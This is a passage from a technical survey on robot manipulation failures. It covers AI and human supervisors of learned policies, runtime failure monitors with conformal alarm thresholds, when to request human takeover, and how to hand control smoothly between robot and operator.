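A robot can sometimes recover from a failing attempt by backing up before it continues. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took 66 failed attempts by OpenVLA-OFT and restarted the simulation many times from saved points along each one. They called a point recoverable if, roughly, at least half of the restarts from it succeeded. When the policy simply carried on, 14 of the failures had a recoverable point. That rose to 34 when the robot could also run a fixed manoeuvre, in which it froze, put down anything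 in the gripper, retreated and returned control to the policy.

The same manoeuvre did harm when used with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened by adding random errors to its movements, cutting the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. The last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of a 220-step attempt, so an alarm in the second half was usually too late for either method.

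A simpler controller can also take over. *Recova* (2026) pairs a learned policy with programmed recovery routines, which start when the policy stops making progress or runs out of steps. On the altered tasks of LIBERO-PRO, it averaged 78.8% success, 7.1 points more than the best earlier system. The routines came from practice runs on the benchmark with different starting positions, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle situations that nobody had prepared for.

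### Another AI system as the supervisor

Shen and colleagues built RoboHarness-Zero, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) supervises a learned policy. Their main test, in November 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to supervise Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 200 simulated kitchen scenes.

1. The policy receives the whole instruction and steers the robot.
2. After every 160 control steps, or eight seconds of robot time, Astra receives pictures from three cameras and the robot's state.
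3. Astra checks progress against its own plan. The gripper must have come at least 2 cm closer to the current target, or the step must be complete.
4. If there is no progress, Astra can reword the instruction while the policy keeps steering.
5. After two confirmed physical failures on the same step, Astra can write a short program that moves the robot, and then return control to the policy. A dropped object or a grab at the wrong one allows this sooner.

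In one scene, the robot had to choose a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board. It hovered at the drawer without picking up the peeler, so Astra told it to place "the green-handled peeler" on the board. The policy delivered a knife instead. Astra then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the policy completed the task.

The researchers also tested a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and a control with no supervisor, in which the software repeated the original instruction every 160 steps.

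| | Policy alone | Instruction repeated | With GPT-6.1 Sol | With GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 200 scenes | 115 (57.5%) | 113 (56.5%) | 126 (63.0%) | 141 (70.5%) |
| Kept, of the policy's 115 successes | – | 96 | 103 | 104 |
| Rescued, of the policy's 85 failures | – | 17 | 23 | 37 |

Astra turned 37 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, a net gain of 26. The control, which repeated the instruction without supervision, also turned 17 failures into successes, because the policy's results vary by chance from run to run. All 11 of the successes that Astra lost also failed in the control, so some of those losses may be due to chance too. But supervision clearly helped, because the control lost as many successes as it gained. Astra also solved 30 scenes that the control missed, while the control solved two that Astra missed.

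The rescues depended on what the policy could already do. Astra rescued 22 of 40 physical failures on tasks that the policy sometimes completed, but only 2 of 10 on tasks the policy had never completed. It rescued 6 of 20 failures caused by a wrong target. When rewording was the strongest intervention, 19 of 31 scenes succeeded. When Astra moved the robot itself, 20 of 65 succeeded, though those were probably harder cases. In three of the failed scenes, a corrective grasp missed and the program then kept the gripper closed, which made a second try impossible.

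Over 50 scenes, the same rules raised the success rate of each of four other policies by 8 to 10 percentage points and lost only one of the policies' 59 successes. But supervision was slow. Astra answered an average of 71 requests per attempt, and waiting for answers took 87% of the running time. A real robot would have to hold still for much of that time, and the researchers have not yet tested the system on one.

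### When help does more good than harm

Any supervisor that can rescue a failure can also spoil a success. Let b be the share of attempts in which the policy succeeds alone, r the share of those successes that survive supervision, and s the share of failures that the supervisor rescues. Shen and colleagues write the success rate under supervision as

br + (1 − b)s

Supervision pays if this is at least b. Moving br to the other side gives

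(1 − b)s ≥ b(1 − r)

The left side is the share of attempts rescued and the right side the share spoiled. Dividing by b and rearranging gives

r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b)/b

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had a success rate of 57.5% (b = 0.575), and Astra rescued 43.5% of its failures (s = 0.435). Astra therefore had to keep at least 68% of the successes (r ≥ 1 − 0.435 × 0.425/0.575 ≈ 0.68) to avoid lowering the overall success rate, and it kept 90.4%.

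If the policy succeeds 95% of the time and s is unchanged, the condition becomes r ≥ 1 − 0.435 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.98. In 1,000 attempts, a supervisor that still kept only 0.904 of the successes would rescue about 22 failures and spoil about 91 successes, lowering the success rate from 95% to 88%. With these values of r and s, supervision lowers the success rate once the policy alone succeeds more than about 82% of the time.

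In practice r may rise with b, because a supervisor has less reason to interfere with a policy that is doing well. On single-skill tasks, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 82% of the time, Astra kept 57 of its 59 successes and still produced a small gain. The condition also treats every failure as equally bad and ignores the time that supervision takes.

The same algebra applies when the supervisor is a person. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, an operator who rescued 89% of its failures would also have to preserve more than 95% of its successes to improve the overall success rate. False alarms and needless takeovers can therefore cancel out the gains from a very good operator's rescues.

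### What a person adds

A person can recover from situations that nobody prepared for. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one operator took over a simulated arm just after the policy controlling it, π0.5, began to fail, and finished the task in 88.8% of attempts. The operator's success rate hardly changed as the tasks became less familiar to the policy, from 88.5% at the easiest level to 88.4% at the hardest, although the typical takeover grew from 7 to 19 seconds. When restarted from similar failures, the policy recovered from 22% at the three easier levels and 8% at the two harder ones.

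The comparison somewhat favours the operator, who knew that something had gone wrong, could take up to 90 seconds and could start from a frozen scene. The gap is still large, and no automatic fallback in the studies above did as well as the operator.

A person also understands what the task is for. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot told to wash a cup, which can make every washing movement correctly and still leave the cup dirty. Software that checks its own results can miss this. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, the best system failed in 4 of 150 trials, and in two of those it had wrongly classified the task as complete. When a valve jams, someone has to decide, based on what is in the pipe, whether to force it, close another valve or call off the job.

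The fallback is also usually a person because a person can be held responsible. Pagliara and colleagues keep final authority with the operator because a missed fault in a nuclear plant can have severe consequences. An organisation can train and certify an operator and ask them afterwards why they went ahead, whereas a neural network produces movements without reasons that an inspector could examine. This argument is weaker when the operator has little chance to intervene, because it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had half a second to make.

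### Takeovers as training data

A recording of a takeover shows what the robot should have done in the situation where it failed, so it can be used to train the policy to recover by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one copy of π0.5 to imitate 2,320 successful takeovers and gave another copy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. On failures that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained on takeovers recovered 51.9% of the time and the other 22.5%.

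The training also lowered the success rate from a normal start, from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because the policy learned the operator's slow movements and often ran out of time. Mixing takeovers and demonstrations in equal parts reduced the loss, with 45.3% recovery and 27.5% success from a normal start. Training on the failed attempts as well brought no clear gain.

Liu and colleagues also mixed human recoveries with demonstrations, and both effects were smaller. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose from 19.3% to 23.6%, while its normal success rate fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. By the condition above, losing about three points at that level matters a lot, because the policy starts normally far more often than it fails. The results are more reliable as a warning than as a procedure to follow, since Li and colleagues used one operator and one training run per method.

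The takeovers required only 14 hours of active control, and marking where each failure began took another 5.4 hours. A company that already pays operators to rescue its robots gets the recordings at almost no extra cost, though someone still has to check and label them.

### What a person costs

The first drawback of falling back on a person is delay. The operator in the bolting trials needed several seconds to take manual control, even with almost no delay on the link. A mug that slips from a gripper one metre up hits the floor in less than half a second, too soon for a person to do anything but deal with the broken mug. The robot's own controllers have to handle anything that fast.

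Human control is often slower than a working policy, and waiting for a free operator adds further delay. Operators also have to be paid while nothing is wrong. Even driverless taxis can need many staff. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts three separate crews who intervene with Waymo's cars while the cars are driving. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he predicts that the key measure for self-driving cars in the United States will be the human intervention rate, meaning how often a person has to step in.

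Operators' skills also fade with less practice. An operator who once steered every day may take over once a week after the policy improves, and then only for cases the software could not solve. Experience matters, as the times per bolt at the Joint European Torus showed. Companies can cut costs by calling people less often, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

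### A passing stage or a permanent arrangement

Some companies treat human help as a temporary measure. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes a home robot whose remote operators use virtual-reality headsets to do chores it cannot yet do alone. These sessions also train its neural network. NEO's manufacturer, 1X, later announced that the robot could learn from internet video and try tasks it had never seen, and 1X's chief executive called this the start of NEO's ability to teach itself. This is the company's own forecast, but better policies do need less human help.

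Nuclear engineers plan to keep human operators involved. In 1998, remote operators replaced a large component inside the Joint European Torus. According to Pagliara and colleagues, new facilities such as ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, are now designed with telerobots from the outset. Engineers are automating more individual steps in such facilities, usually under supervisory control, so the operator still makes the final decisions.

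The view that human fallback is a passing stage is more convincing for household chores than for nuclear plants. Failures in household chores do little harm, and every takeover can become training data. Nuclear engineers have fewer failures to learn from, and each one can be far more serious. A robot that tightens 2,000 bolts with 99.9% reliability still gets about two wrong. In a fusion plant, one bad joint may stop work until someone repairs it by remote control.

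## How a system decides that a person must take over

The simplest trigger is a button, like the space bar in Hofland's drawer experiment. A button needs no model of the task, and an operator can press it for failures that nobody foresaw. It works only if someone is watching, though, so it is of little use to an operator who backs up ten robots and can watch only one at a time. With the other triggers, software does part of the watching.

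### Limits and missing messages

Software can stop the robot when a measured force, speed or position crosses a fixed limit. A force limit must be above the forces of normal work and below those that do damage. In the bolting trials the compliant arm's peak force averaged about 50 newtons and the rigid arm's about 163, so a limit of 100 newtons would probably have separated a good coupling from a bad one. A workspace limit needs a margin for braking. An arm that moves at 250 mm/s and brakes at 1,000 mm/s² travels another 250² / (2 × 1,000) ≈ 31 mm after the stop command, so a boundary 20 mm in front of a wall is too close.

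A timer can detect when the link fails. Suppose commands should arrive every 10 milliseconds and 1% of them come late, independently of one another. If the robot stops after three late messages in a row, it stops needlessly about once in three hours. If it waits for five in a row, it does so about once in three years, but an arm moving at 100 mm/s travels 5 mm in those 50 milliseconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so engineers have to measure the pattern on their own link. When the link is down, the robot's request for help cannot get through either, so the robot has to manage by itself until the link returns.

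Engineers can test triggers like these one by one, and an inspector can check the numbers, but the triggers don't detect failures that break no limit. The robot that closed the toaster oven with the kebab still on the counter, for example, stayed within its force limit and its workspace.

### When progress stalls

A stall trigger compares the robot's progress with the progress expected by that point in the task. In Shen and colleagues' tests, for instance, the AI supervisor required the gripper to move at least 2 cm closer to its target every eight seconds.

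In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) looked through failed runs of three VLA models and found that they failed to make progress in different ways. OpenVLA often froze in nearly one position. π0 tended to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, and its variant π0-FAST swung the arm about without making progress. A trigger that measures only movement would detect the frozen arm but miss the other two failures.

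A neural network can instead estimate progress from camera images. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) adapted such a network, RoboMeter, to raise an alarm when its estimate fell below the range seen in successful runs. RoboMeter did almost as well as their own camera-based monitor, but it gave some failed runs high progress scores, apparently because it missed small visual differences between good and bad attempts. Any test of progress also has trouble distinguishing a slow robot from a failing one.

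### What a learned monitor measures

A runtime monitor reduces the state of the run to a score that should rise as failure becomes more likely. Designers have tried several sources for this score.

One is the distance between the current run and the runs on which the policy was trained. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a detector called FLOAT on this idea. The policy's image encoder turns every camera view into a list of numbers, and the detector can compare two views by the angle between their lists. FLOAT then matches the whole run so far with a whole demonstration, using a method called optimal transport. It spreads one unit of weight evenly over the moments of the run and another over the moments of the demonstration, and looks for the cheapest way to pair them up:

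λ = min over demonstrations of Σ μ_ij · c_ij

Here c_ij is the distance between moment i of the demonstration and moment j of the run, and μ_ij is the weight on that pair in the pairing with the smallest weighted total distance. If a run and a demonstration have two moments each, with matching moments 0.1 and 0.2 apart and crossed pairs 0.8 and 0.9 apart, the smallest total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. FLOAT repeats this for every demonstration and keeps the lowest total as the run's score. A run that resembles none of the demonstrations gets a high score. Because the score covers the whole run, one strange image changes it little.

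A policy may, however, work well in unfamiliar conditions, such as on a table with a new tablecloth. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a monitor called FIPER that combines novelty with disagreement between repeated predictions.

FIPER measures novelty with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on images from successful runs. The novelty score is the gap between their outputs, which is small on familiar images and larger on unfamiliar ones. To measure disagreement, FIPER has the policy predict its next stretch of movement many times from the same images and computes the entropy of the predictions, which is low when they fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading because a policy that can pass a post on either side produces widely spread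 predictions, even though those for each side may agree closely. FIPER sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums are too high.

Repeated prediction takes time. On the hardware Liu and colleagues used, the VLA model π0.5 took 67 milliseconds to predict its movements once, and FIPER took 225 milliseconds with 32 predictions.

Detecting failure from the policy's own internal signals takes less computation. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that when π0-FAST was failing, the activity in its last layer moved into much the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn that activity into a score. Computing the score adds less than a millisecond. Unlike FLOAT and FIPER, SAFE needs examples of failure, but nobody has to mark when each failure began.

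Most of a failed run usually looks normal, so a detector trained to treat all of it as failure learns from many wrong labels. Ma and colleagues show runs in which SAFE's alarm came too early and others in which it came too late. They have people mark the moment of failure in the 15% of training runs about which the detector is least sure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids these extra labels. Its detector, which also uses internal signals, only has to score the worst moment of a failed run above the worst moment of a successful one, and keep its scores lower before the sharpest jump in score than after it.

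All of these monitors assess the current state or the policy's currently planned actions. Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, also assesses a predicted future state. A detector scores the current camera view, and a second network predicts what the detector's summary of the view will be after the robot's next few movements. The detector also scores this prediction, and either score can raise the alarm. When the researchers gave the second network movements from a different run of the same task, its accuracy dropped from 76% to 67%, so its predictions do depend on the planned movements.

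### How a score becomes an alarm

Interpreting a score requires a threshold for what is too high. Most of these monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a set of successful runs, called the calibration runs.

In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record 19 successful runs and note the highest score that each one reached.
2. Choose the share of successful runs that may set off a false alarm, α, say 10%.
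3. Sort the 19 numbers and take the one at position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18 as the threshold.

A new successful run is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top two, so there is a 2 in 20 (10%) chance of that happening. This holds however the scores are distributed, as long as the new run is of the same kind as the calibration runs.

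Scores often drift upward during a good run, so SAFE and several other methods use a threshold that changes with time. They compute the average score of successful runs at every moment and place a band above it, wide enough that only a share α of successful runs ever leaves it. If a designer instead set a separate 95% threshold for each of 50 moments, and the moments were independent, 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, of good runs would cross at least one threshold. Real scores are correlated from moment to moment, which reduces the effect, but Liu and colleagues still found that separate thresholds gave much earlier alarms and lower accuracy, 62% against 74% on OpenVLA.

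The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. To guarantee anything about detecting failures, the designer would need a representative set of failures, and Römer and colleagues point out that collecting one can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

Even for false alarms, the guarantee is easily lost. Small calibration sets cannot support strict limits. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs for each real-world task, so the lowest false-alarm rate that the ranking argument can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%, but they tested settings from 1% to 10%. Their best results also came from a simpler threshold that the guarantee does not cover.

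The false-alarm rate also depends on how a system combines its monitors. If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, requiring both to agree keeps the combined rate at or below 15%, but letting either one trigger an alarm can raise it to 30%. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, ReAP's two parts each had a limit of 15%, and together they raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%). On π0, they did so on only 3 of 90.

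The most serious lapse comes when conditions at the site change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm after adding clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. With π0 as the policy, SAFE scored 0.41, while declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with clutter and rewording to the training and calibration data raised SAFE's score to 0.54. With π0-FAST, the same change raised it from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always declaring failure. According to the paper, this improves the thresholds in practice but does not restore the formal guarantee.

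A site that retrains its policy also has to calibrate again, because the new policy produces different scores.

### ARMADA and its queue of requests

Yu and colleagues used a monitor in ARMADA, a complete system in which several robots run at once and request help when needed.

For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 50 demonstrations. The robot then made 30 attempts, and they set FLOAT's threshold at a high percentile of the scores from the successful ones. During these attempts, the software adjusted the percentile, which should lower the threshold after a missed failure and raise it after a false alarm. The rule as printed would do the reverse, and the paper's measure of distance between images increases as the images become more alike. Both are probably slips. The robot then made 30 more attempts to test the threshold, which was now fixed.

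When a robot's score crosses the threshold, its computer places a request in a shared queue. The system takes the earliest request, finds a free operator, moves the arm back to an earlier point in the run if necessary, and gives the operator control. Handling requests in order is simple and treats them all equally, but it ignores urgency, so a robot holding a tilted cup can wait behind one that is standing still.

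The researchers report that FLOAT reached nearly 95% accuracy on average over four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. That was more than 20 points above the best earlier monitor they tested. They define accuracy as

(share of failed runs with an alarm + share of successful runs without one) / 2

This average, often called balanced accuracy, keeps a monitor from scoring well just by always predicting the more common outcome. But an alarm counts as correct if it comes at any point during a failed run, even in the last second.

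The tasks also differ a good deal. A separate comparison gives details for two of them:

| | Pouring marbles | Hanging a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm | 98% | 78% |
| Successful runs without an alarm | 91% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Normal steps without an alarm | 99.3% | 96.8% |

If the four-task average included these figures, it could be at most 94% even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, so the headline number probably comes from other runs. In the last row, only 3% of normal steps on the mug task set off an alarm, but these errors accumulated over each run, and 18% of successful runs had at least one.

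Yu and colleagues also examined FLOAT's errors. In one run the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug, so the score rose and FLOAT requested help, but the robot then hung the mug by itself. In another, FLOAT missed an early mistake and reacted only after several more steps. Both errors follow from FLOAT's design, which can respond only once a run has visibly departed from the demonstrations.

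ARMADA used people's time well. After two rounds of retraining on the takeovers, its success rate had risen by an average of 26 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person to watch throughout. Its intervention rate fell by 23 points, against 9 with Sirius, though it had started higher because ARMADA moves robots back and has people restore the scene. In a towel-folding test, operators had more than twice as much correcting to do in 20 minutes with three robots working in parallel as with one. That helps in gathering training data but is less welcome when the aim is to reduce the operators' workload.

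### Late warnings and needless ones

The other monitors' scores are lower, partly because their tests were harder. SAFE's developers tested it on tasks it had not been trained on and measured how well it separated failed from successful runs, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE scored 78 and the best older method scored 74. SAFE also did best on the real arm. But its thresholds came from its training tasks, so the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly extend to the new ones.

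How well such a detector works on new tasks seems to depend on how many tasks it was trained on. When Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on seven of ten household tasks with OpenVLA, it scored 73 on the other three. When Ma and colleagues trained it on three and tested it on the other seven, it scored 55, close to chance. Park and colleagues found similar variation on a real arm. On cube tasks, SAFE's balanced accuracy was 99% for familiar tasks and 80% for new ones, while on kitchen tasks it rose from 78% to 88%. Their own detector was more consistent, with at least 91% in all four cases.

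FIPER's tests covered five tasks, such as stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and included runs in which the researchers had changed the objects or their positions. FIPER caught 91% of the failures and raised its alarm, on average, 30% of the way through the time allowed. It also raised an alarm on 35% of the successful runs. With the stricter threshold that carries the conformal guarantee, false alarms fell to 16%, but FIPER caught only 72% of the failures and raised its alarm, on average, 47% of the way through. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, FIPER caught practically every failure almost at once, but it also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

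A warning 30% of the way through a run may be too late if the robot dropped the cup at 20%. Liu and colleagues therefore timed alarms relative to the start of the failure, which an AI model had estimated from the recorded images. They compared ReAP with several other monitors, including two that rely on the policy's uncertainty. STAC checks whether the policy's consecutive predictions agree where they overlap, and Diff-DAgger uses the error that the policy was trained to reduce. The false-alarm shares below are calculated from the balanced accuracy and the number of failures caught.

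| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm, relative to start of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% of the run late |
| | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5% late |
| | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% early |
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12% early |
| | STAC | 94% | 78% | 8% early |
| | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 18% late |
| | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 2% late |
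| | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 5% early |

The early warnings from STAC and Diff-DAgger are nearly worthless, because a monitor that sounds an alarm on almost every run will usually do so before a failure. The comparison is partly unfair to FIPER, whose timing was poor on OpenVLA, because that policy predicts one movement at a time and the researchers had to construct the repeated predictions FIPER needs. ReAP is the only monitor in the table that warned early on average and kept false alarms low, and it did so on only one of the two policies. ReAP's developers ran the comparison, and the start of each failure is approximate. On tasks ReAP had not been trained on, its balanced accuracy fell to 68%.

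Even an early warning may leave a person little time. In a 30-second run, 8% is 2.4 seconds, and the bolting operator needed 3 to 10 seconds just to take manual control. A monitor of this kind can trigger a stop before the damage is done, but in most tasks it can't bring in a person that quickly.

Some alarms also correctly detect an error that does not require a person to take over. Ma and colleagues found runs in which the robot went astray, then recovered and finished the task without help.

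### Why half the alarms can be false

Balanced accuracy hides how often an operator who answers an alarm will find a healthy robot. That depends on how often the robot fails.

Suppose that 5% of runs fail and that a monitor correctly classifies 95% of failed runs and 95% of successful ones. In 1,000 runs, it would catch an average of 47.5 of the 50 failures and raise false alarms on 47.5 of the 950 successes. Half of its alarms would be false, even though it would be better than almost any monitor in the table above.

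| Monitor | Runs that fail | True alarms in 1,000 runs | False alarms in 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Right 95% of the time | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Right 95% of the time | 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| FIPER's rates (91% caught, 35% false) | 5% | 45.5 | 332.5 | 12% |

Most published tests resemble the first row. The policies in Liu and colleagues' simulations failed in 20% to 52% of runs, so most alarms from a decent monitor were right. With a much better policy, most of the same monitor's alarms would be false, and the share of false alarms would grow as the policy improved. A needless takeover can also spoil a run that would have succeeded.

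Cutting false alarms makes a monitor's alarms more reliable than catching the last few failures does. If 5% of runs fail and a monitor catches 95% of those failures, nine out of ten alarms will be correct only if it raises false alarms on no more than about 0.56% of successful runs, or one in 180. By the ranking argument, a conformal threshold that strict needs at least 179 successful calibration runs, all from the site as it is now. That is several times as many as any of these studies used for one task.

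### Asking within a budget

ThriftyDAgger, an early model for robots that ask for help, accounts for operators' limited time. Ryan Hoque and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2021. The robot asks a person to take over when it fails either of two tests, and the takeovers become training data.

The novelty test compares the movements proposed by several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. The proposals are nearly the same when the training data includes many similar situations, and they vary widely when it doesn't. The risk test uses a network that estimates the chance of still reaching the goal after the proposed movement. It covers familiar but delicate situations, such as a peg just above a tight hole, where the copies may agree on a movement that fails. FIPER requires two signals together to avoid false alarms.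 ThriftyDAgger requests help on either signal, because a missed request also means losing useful training data.

The designer chooses how often the robot may request help. With a target of 5%, each test's threshold is the value that 5% of the robot's past steps would have crossed. The actual rate can be somewhat higher because either test can trigger a request. In one study, ten people supervised three robots while doing a concentration task. The people's performance was 58% higher and the robots' 80% higher than with the next best method.

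A budget on help requests protects the operator, but it doesn't depend on how much help the robot needs. If someone knocks a camera out of place, every step may be risky. A threshold that keeps readjusting to hold the request rate at 5% would suppress most requests just when the robot needs help.

### When asking is worth the cost

Alternatively, the system can ask a person to take over whenever the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of the switch. This calculation has to include the chance that the operator would have stepped in without being asked.

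Let p be the probability that the run is failing, given the current score. A requested handover costs K, which covers the operator's time, the interruption and the risk of spoiling a good run. An unrescued failure costs L, and the operator rescues a share h of the failing runs they take over. If the run is failing and the robot does not request a handover, the operator notices and takes over with probability q, at a cost K′ that may be higher than K because the takeover is unexpected. For simplicity, assume that the operator never interrupts a healthy run unasked and that h is the same for requested and unrequested takeovers.

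Asking costs K + p(1 − h)L. Staying silent costs

p · [q(K′ + (1 − h)L) + (1 − q)L]

Asking is cheaper when

p > K / (qK′ + (1 − q)hL)

Suppose a handover takes 30 seconds, a failure loses ten minutes and an operator rescues 90% of failures. If nobody is watching, q, the chance that an operator catches a failure unprompted, is 0, and the robot should ask for help once p, the probability of failure, exceeds 30/540, or 5.6%. If an operator is watching and would catch half of the failures unprompted, spending 40 seconds on each, the threshold rises to 30/290, or 10%. If the operator would catch 90%, it is 33%. A closely watched robot should therefore ask much less often than one that shares its operator with nine others, even if the two robots and their monitors are identical.

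The rule also shows when false alarms are tolerable. An alarm that is right half the time is above the threshold in all three cases, so it is worth answering. With FIPER's rates and a failure rate of 5%, the chance of failure after an alarm is 12%, which is enough to call an operator who isn't watching and barely enough to call one who would catch half the failures anyway. But if the robot is only tidying up and a failure wastes 30 seconds, a rescue saves at most 27 seconds. The handover takes 30, so the robot should never call an operator who isn't watching, however good its monitor is.

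The probability of failure, p, is hard to estimate. A score of 0.7 from SAFE or FLOAT does not mean a 70% chance of failure, and conformal prediction doesn't convert it into one. An operator would need records of how often runs with that score failed at that site and with that policy. In a plant where failures are rare and expensive, collecting enough records may take years, so in practice someone has to choose the threshold by judgement.

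## Transferring control to the operator and back

An operator who answers an alarm in time can still make things worse if the transfer of control jolts the robot. Suppose a robot arm is hanging a mug on a hook and its monitor raises an alarm because the mug's handle has missed. The handover and the return then take six steps:

1. Alarm: the software asks for a person, or a person who is watching decides to step in.
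2. Stop or continue: the robot holds its position or keeps working until the operator is ready.
3. Alignment: the operator matches the hand controller to the robot's pose.
4. Switch: the robot starts to follow the operator.
5. Correction: the operator hangs the mug.
6. Return: the operator lets go, and the software plans the next movement.

### Stopping and moving back

*HELP* (2026) describes a multi-robot system in which a robot stops before the operator takes control. When the takeover signal arrives, the robot's computer deletes the movements the policy has planned and puts the robot on standby. The operator gets control as soon as the commands from their virtual-reality controllers are synchronised with the robot. A second person on the floor can use a Bluetooth keyboard to put any robot on standby.

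A robot can keep moving until the operator takes control if the operator's controls already match its pose and the link is fast. If the link is slow, stopping the robot first is safer. An arm moving at 50 mm/s travels 25 mm during a half-second round-trip delay, so a handle that matches the arm's position on the operator's screen would be off by 25 mm when the operator took control.

The robot can also return to its state from a few seconds earlier before the operator takes over. Zhu, Yao and colleagues built this into a robot with two arms and two 20-joint hands (*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, 2026). The software stores the robot's states from the last five seconds, and the operator picks one for the robot to return to, so the correction starts before the error has grown. In *RaC* (2025), the operators instead steer the robot back themselves to a state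 covered by the policy's training data before correcting it.

Rewinding has to happen early. Yu and colleagues point out that a mug that misses its holder may fall on its side, which makes the task hard even for a person. A five-second window can also be too short, because a monitor as late as FIPER was with the policy π0 would, in a 30-second run, raise its alarm an average of 5.4 seconds after the failure began.

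After an error, software can choose which earlier state the robot returns to. In *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software scores each recent state by how well the task was going. After a small error, such as a slightly crooked grasp, the robot returns to the highest-scoring of its latest states. After a more serious error during contact, the software searches further back and considers only states in which the robot wasn't touching anything.

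According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), rewinding works only if the progress is reversible, a valid return point exists and the robot can physically return to it. Retracing the arm's path does not move objects back, so a cup that the gripper has pushed 4 cm stays where it is. If the robot grasped the cup three seconds ago, a five-second rewind that includes the gripper would release it in mid-air. Zhu and colleagues did not collect takeovers for one of their five tasks, turning a marker pen inside the hand, because they could not restore the pen's position.

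Rewinding mainly helps by giving the operator a better starting point. It does little for a policy that then continues alone. In simulations for *CARE* (2026), returning to an earlier state and resuming gave only limited improvement, while training the policy on explicit corrections gave much more.

### Why the switch can cause an accident

Many hand controllers send positions, so the gripper goes wherever the handle is. Suppose the handle is 5 cm to the right of the robot's position and control switches within one 2-millisecond cycle. The command then asks for

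0.05 m / 0.002 s = 25 m/s

No ordinary robot arm can move that fast, so the arm lunges to the right or trips its safety stop. A compliant arm lunges less violently, but with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm it still pushes with 50 mm × 0.5 N/mm = 25 newtons on anything that holds it back. A speed limit of 250 mm/s doesn't solve the problem, because the arm still covers the 5 cm in 0.2 seconds, before most people can react, and ends up in the wrong place.

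Transferring control to the operator is riskier for robot hands than for arms. While the robot grips a tool, the operator's hand is often relaxed and half open. If the robot copies that hand's pose when the operator takes over, its fingers open and the tool falls.

### Blending from the last command to the live one

The software can spread the jump over time:

x_cmd = (1 − s/T) · x_last + (s/T) · x_live

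Here x_last is the last command before the switch, x_live is the position the operator commands now, s is the time since the switch and T is the length of the blend. If T is 2 seconds and the handle stays 5 cm from x_last, the command moves at an average of 25 mm/s instead of 25 m/s. The arithmetic resembles shared control with α falling from 1 to 0, except that the software's command is frozen and its share ends after T seconds. Zhu and colleagues use a two-second blend for the joints of their robot's hands.

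During those two seconds the operator has only partial control. Halfway through, the robot carries out only half of any sudden hand movement by the operator, which matters if the mug is already slipping. Blending also slows the robot's movement to the operator's pose without changing that pose, so if the operator's hand is open, the robot still drops the tool.

Research on cars supports a gradual transfer when the machine cannot stop and wait. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) recorded ten drivers in a simulator, built a model of each one's steering and simulated takeovers at 120 km/h. An immediate switch caused the largest errors in both lane-change tests. Sharing control equally for five seconds cut the error in the harder test by about 11%. The best rule gave the software a larger share whenever the car strayed from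 its path. In one driver's simulated lane change, this rule roughly halved the range of the steering input.

However, no real driver took over in these simulations. The formula for the best rule also gives the driver at most half the control until the five seconds are up, so a smaller sudden change remains at the end.

### Counting only movement after the switch

Anchoring removes the initial jump by ignoring where the operator's hand was at the switch:

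x_cmd(t) = x_robot(t₀) + [x_hand(t) − x_hand(t₀)]

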